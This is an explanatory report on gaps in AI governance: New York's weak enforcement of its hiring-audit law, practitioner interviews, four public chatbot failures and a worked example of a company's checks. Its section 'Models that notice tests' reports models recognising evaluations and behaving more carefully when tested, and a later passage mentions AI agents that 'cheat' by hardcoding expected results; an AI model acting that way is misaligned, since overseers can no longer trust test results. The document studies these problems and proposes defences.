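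Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to publish the results. The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, lists the failings, which included incomplete records, few proactive investigations and poor reviews of the bias audits. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

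The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The auditors also made 12 test calls to see whether complaints would reach the right office, and three of the calls did.

New York had a written duty and an agency that checked compliance with it, but the check detected little. If all 17 problems were real, the agency caught at most 6% of them, while the invented company's judge model catches 80% of wrong refund answers. A survey covering only whether the city reviewed employers' audits would have missed this weakness, because the answer was yes.

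### How organisations differ

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners from fields such as telecommunications, defence, banking and government in March and April 2026. The interviews covered AI in software and in software development. The sectors differed most in governance. Regulated companies mostly get their rules from outside, while firms that sell business software have to create their own. One retail bank, for instance, required human involvement in every AI system.

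A national government's digital service was at the other extreme. About 94% of its development staff used AI tools every day while the policies were still being written, and its lead described the situation as a "wild west". Even so, his team had decided that no language model should receive real personal data, and it built software to mask those data first. This team had a working control before it had a policy. A survey of published policies would therefore miss the control, and a new manager could remove it without breaking any written rule.

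A written requirement can be precise and still have no practical check. An architect of driver-assistance systems had a target of no more than one failure in 100 million hours, and he said the industry had no method for showing that a system with AI met such a target. Part of the difficulty is the amount of testing required. A single car would have to drive without a failure for 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, before anyone could be 95% confident that it met the target.

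Human review can also weaken while the policy stays the same. Several interviewees said that AI output was growing faster than people's capacity to check it. The banker worried that employees who let AI do their core thinking were losing the ability to judge its answers. These accounts illustrate how a control can stop working without anyone deciding to drop it, but they don't establish how common such problems are, because the study interviewed only 18 people, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts.

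### How the gaps arise

A company can't test a system it doesn't know about. City & State reported in August 2026 on a second state audit, which found that New York City relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. A record count could reflect better reporting or more AI use, and it doesn't show how many tools are missing from the list.

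A second list helps to estimate this. Suppose the invented company's departments report 20 AI systems. The finance team goes through the software invoices and finds 15, of which 10 are already on the first list. The company now knows of 25. Biologists use the same kind of overlap to estimate animal populations:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ systems on both = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

About five systems are probably on neither list. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. But free tools that employees use without telling anyone appear on neither, so the real number is probably higher.

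Checking invoices also won't reveal AI added to software the company already has. The supplier of the invented company's recruitment software might add a feature that ranks applicants without changing the price, and nobody at the company would remember choosing to use AI. But recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so a company that expected no high-risk duties in December 2027 would have some. The company can require suppliers by contract to announce new AI features and leave them switched off until the company has tested them.

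Sometimes a company has tested a system, but the live version differs from the one it tested. In a case from Bosch and colleagues' interviews, engineers had a good procedure but skipped it, giving a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without repeating its tests. On a trial run, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop.

A chatbot's risks can change even when the product team has changed nothing. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026) points out that replacing one model with another can alter an application's quality, cost and contractual risks while its purpose stays the same. The invented company can have software compare the live system, including its model version, system instructions and filters, with the approved version every hour. If an engineer switches off the card filter during an outage and forgets to switch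 it back on, the check will fail within the hour.

An automated check does little good if nobody has to respond when it fails. Frontier, an analyst firm, gives the example of an agent with perfect logs that spends its budget before anyone reads them. The invented company's alarms already take weeks to detect a small rise in violations, and sending them to a shared mailbox could easily add a few more weeks. The company therefore assigns each alarm to a named person. If that person doesn't respond within two working days, the alarm goes to the head of compliance. After five days, the software sends all refund questions to staff, which the product team dislikes enough that it reads its alarms.

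People also have to be willing to use the response. In an internal test at a defence company, an attack made a surveillance system talk about puppies instead of ships. The company's only remedy was a complete reset, which would erase everything the system had learned. Staff may well put off using such a drastic remedy.

Temporary exceptions often become permanent. The invented company's product manager promised to look into the refused billing questions within a month. If he forgets, the next version may refuse just as many and still look normal, because it is compared with the live version. The company can avoid this by storing each exception's end date in the same file as the pass marks and having the release software treat the warning as a failure after that date.

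The old refund page had no owner. The billing department wrote the policy, the web team published the page and the product team built the retrieval system, so each could assume that one of the others would remove it. A test set can't find every duty that no department has taken on, since only about 12% of the rules that Datla and colleagues extracted could be checked from an application's inputs and outputs. Software can enforce ownership, at least for documents. The invented company gives every page an owner and a review date, and its retrieval system ignores any page whose date has passed. If the owner of the refund page is on holiday when the review date passes, the chatbot has to send refund questions to staff, which is inconvenient but safer than using the old page.

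Frontier bases its analysis on what vendors of governance software have published and advises companies on what to buy. It helps distinguish these problems but doesn't measure how often they occur. Public failures give some idea of how much damage these problems cause.

### Four chatbot failures

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's page, which the reply linked to, said the discount did not apply after travel. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answer and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

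Air Canada lacked a check that compared the chatbot's answers with current policy. A few test questions based on the bereavement page would probably have exposed the fault, if the chatbot gave the same answer each time. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so nobody outside the company can be sure.

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to give business owners reliable information about local rules. In March 2024 journalists at The Markup reported that it was telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal. The city kept the chatbot online after the report. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he planned to shut it down.

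A small test set of legal questions with known answers would have caught these errors before the launch. The journalists ran much the same test by hand. After their report, the city knew about the failures, but no rule forced anyone to act on them. A hard gate against advice to break the law would have required the city to switch off the affected topics until it fixed the errors.

The fault at Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, would have been harder to find in advance. In April 2025 some customers found that moving to a second computer logged them out of the first. When they asked why, an AI support agent called Sam replied by email that a subscription covered only one device, but Cursor had no such policy. Some customers had cancelled before a co-founder apologised and said the company now labelled AI-written support emails.

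A test set written before release might not have included the question, because customers asked it only after the logouts began. A live filter that required a company document to support every claim would have had a better chance of catching the false answer, because the policy didn't exist and no document could have supported it.

The invented company's nightly check would have caught the missing label on the website, in the app or in text messages. But if the company started answering emails with AI and nobody added email to the check, all six test conversations would still pass, even when the emails had no label.

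In the fourth case, McDonald's restaurants in the United States screened job applicants with Olivia, a chatbot bought from Paradox.ai. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry logged in to the system behind it through an old test account with "123456" as both username and password. They could then open other applicants' conversations by changing a number in a request. The system held up to 64 million records, though the researchers looked at only a few. Paradox.ai fixed the faults within a day and said that nobody had used the test account since 2019.

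Two ordinary security checks would have shown that applicants' contact details were exposed, which no test of Olivia's replies would have done. One is a monthly search for unused accounts. The other is a direct request for someone else's records, like those the invented company's second developer sent to its billing software. McDonald's could have required its supplier to run both.

Journalists and researchers noticed these four failures because the mistakes were striking or the companies were well known. A chatbot that gives one customer in fifty the wrong deadline is unlikely to make the news, so these cases can't show which faults are most common.

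### Models that notice tests

Even a good pre-release test may not show how a language model will behave in use, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may then behave differently. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI has said its newer models can often detect tests too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

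A model can notice that it is being tested without changing its answer, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to separate the two. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its automated audits and found that in 43% of the conversations, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount the test results.

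The problem is probably small for the invented company's refund questions, because they look like customers' messages and contain few signs of a test. When the chatbot gives the wrong refund period, the usual cause is an old document or a misreading, and the model can't correct either just by detecting a test.

The company's safety prompts are a bigger concern because they are often obviously artificial. If the model is more careful with them than with real customers, the safety score will be too high. An agent may find even more clues that it is being tested, such as a copy of the telephone company's billing software in which every customer is called "Test User" and every bill is for exactly €100.

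The company can test whether its refund agent behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Suppose it gives the agent 400 dishonest requests, once with realistic customer records and once with records clearly labelled as test data. For 11 requests the agent pays only in the realistic version, and for 2 it pays only in the labelled one. If the labels made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time, so the agent is probably more careful when it can tell it is being tested. The realistic result is then the better guide to live behaviour, but it may still be too favourable because the agent might have suspected a test there too. For the same reason, an equal split would not prove that awareness had no effect.

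This is a reason to use realistic test data, grade live conversations, and set limits in the billing software, where they apply whether or not the agent behaves as if it is being monitored.

### Do checks reward box-ticking?

People can adapt to tests too. *AI risk report warns financial services against tick-box governance* (Martin, 2026) describes a warning from Australia's Actuaries Institute and the University of Technology Sydney that companies may focus on passing checks and lose sight of their purpose.

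Test scores are easy to inflate. If a hypothetical chatbot passes 190 of 200 refund questions, it scores 95%. A product manager whose bonus depends on the score could add 200 very easy questions. If the chatbot passes them all, its score rises to 97.5% without any improvement for customers. Similarly, one of Bosch and colleagues' interviewees said that testers have to look for AI agents that "cheat" by writing the expected results into their code instead of solving the problem.

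A check can also be too narrow. *Null Compliance* (2024) explains that the audits under New York's hiring law measure only whether a tool's results differ by race and sex. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for her English. If the app made this mistake equally often for every group, an employer using it could still publish a bias audit with a perfect ratio.

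One common response is to bring in outside testers, who have no launch date to meet. Knovel's discovery of the leak in City Developments' chatbot shows that they can find serious faults in a system already in use. The evidence is selective, though, because participants in Singapore's programme decide whether to publish their results. The New York law requires an independent auditor, but this doesn't help with the German answers because the auditor still measures what the law specifies. Outside testers are most useful when they can choose some of the tests.

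Small companies can get a little of the same benefit cheaply. A telecommunications architect told Bosch and colleagues that the AI system that writes code should not also write the safeguards that check it, because the same misunderstanding would then appear in both. The invented company can apply this principle by having someone outside the product team write a quarter of the test questions.

A second reply is to publish the methods and results so that outsiders can criticise them. New York tried this, with disappointing results. *Null Compliance* reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. An outsider therefore can't tell an employer that ignored its duty from one that had none. Publication would be more informative if exempt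 employers also had to say so and explain why.

Publishing the exact questions is also risky because developers may train models on them. One interviewee told Bosch and colleagues that it is hard to build a test that a model has not already seen. A company can publish how it writes and grades its questions but keep some questions secret. If the invented chatbot scores 98% on its 200 familiar questions and 90% on 200 new ones of similar difficulty, the gap is too large to be due to chance, and the team has probably tuned the chatbot to the old questions.

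The third reply is to grade random samples of live conversations, which is the hardest kind of check to prepare for because customers write the questions. APRA's criticism of sample-based assurance applies mainly to reviewing a few cases once a year, not to a weekly sample. The product team could still improve its figures by loosening the judge model's instructions, so compliance has to control those instructions.

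The case for outside testers, publication and live sampling rests more on reasoning than on results. None of these surveys, audits or interviews compares harm to customers at companies that use these measures with harm at companies that don't. The comptroller's audit comes closest to a direct test, since the state's auditors reviewed the city's work and found many more problems than the city had.

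Any company can copy that exercise on a small scale. Once a quarter, the invented company's internal auditors regrade 50 replies that the judge model passed, without seeing the judge's reasons. Given the judge's usual error rates, they expect to find no wrong replies, or perhaps one. In one quarter they find five, all telling customers that refunds take three days. That was true until the company changed banks, but nobody had updated the judge's instructions.
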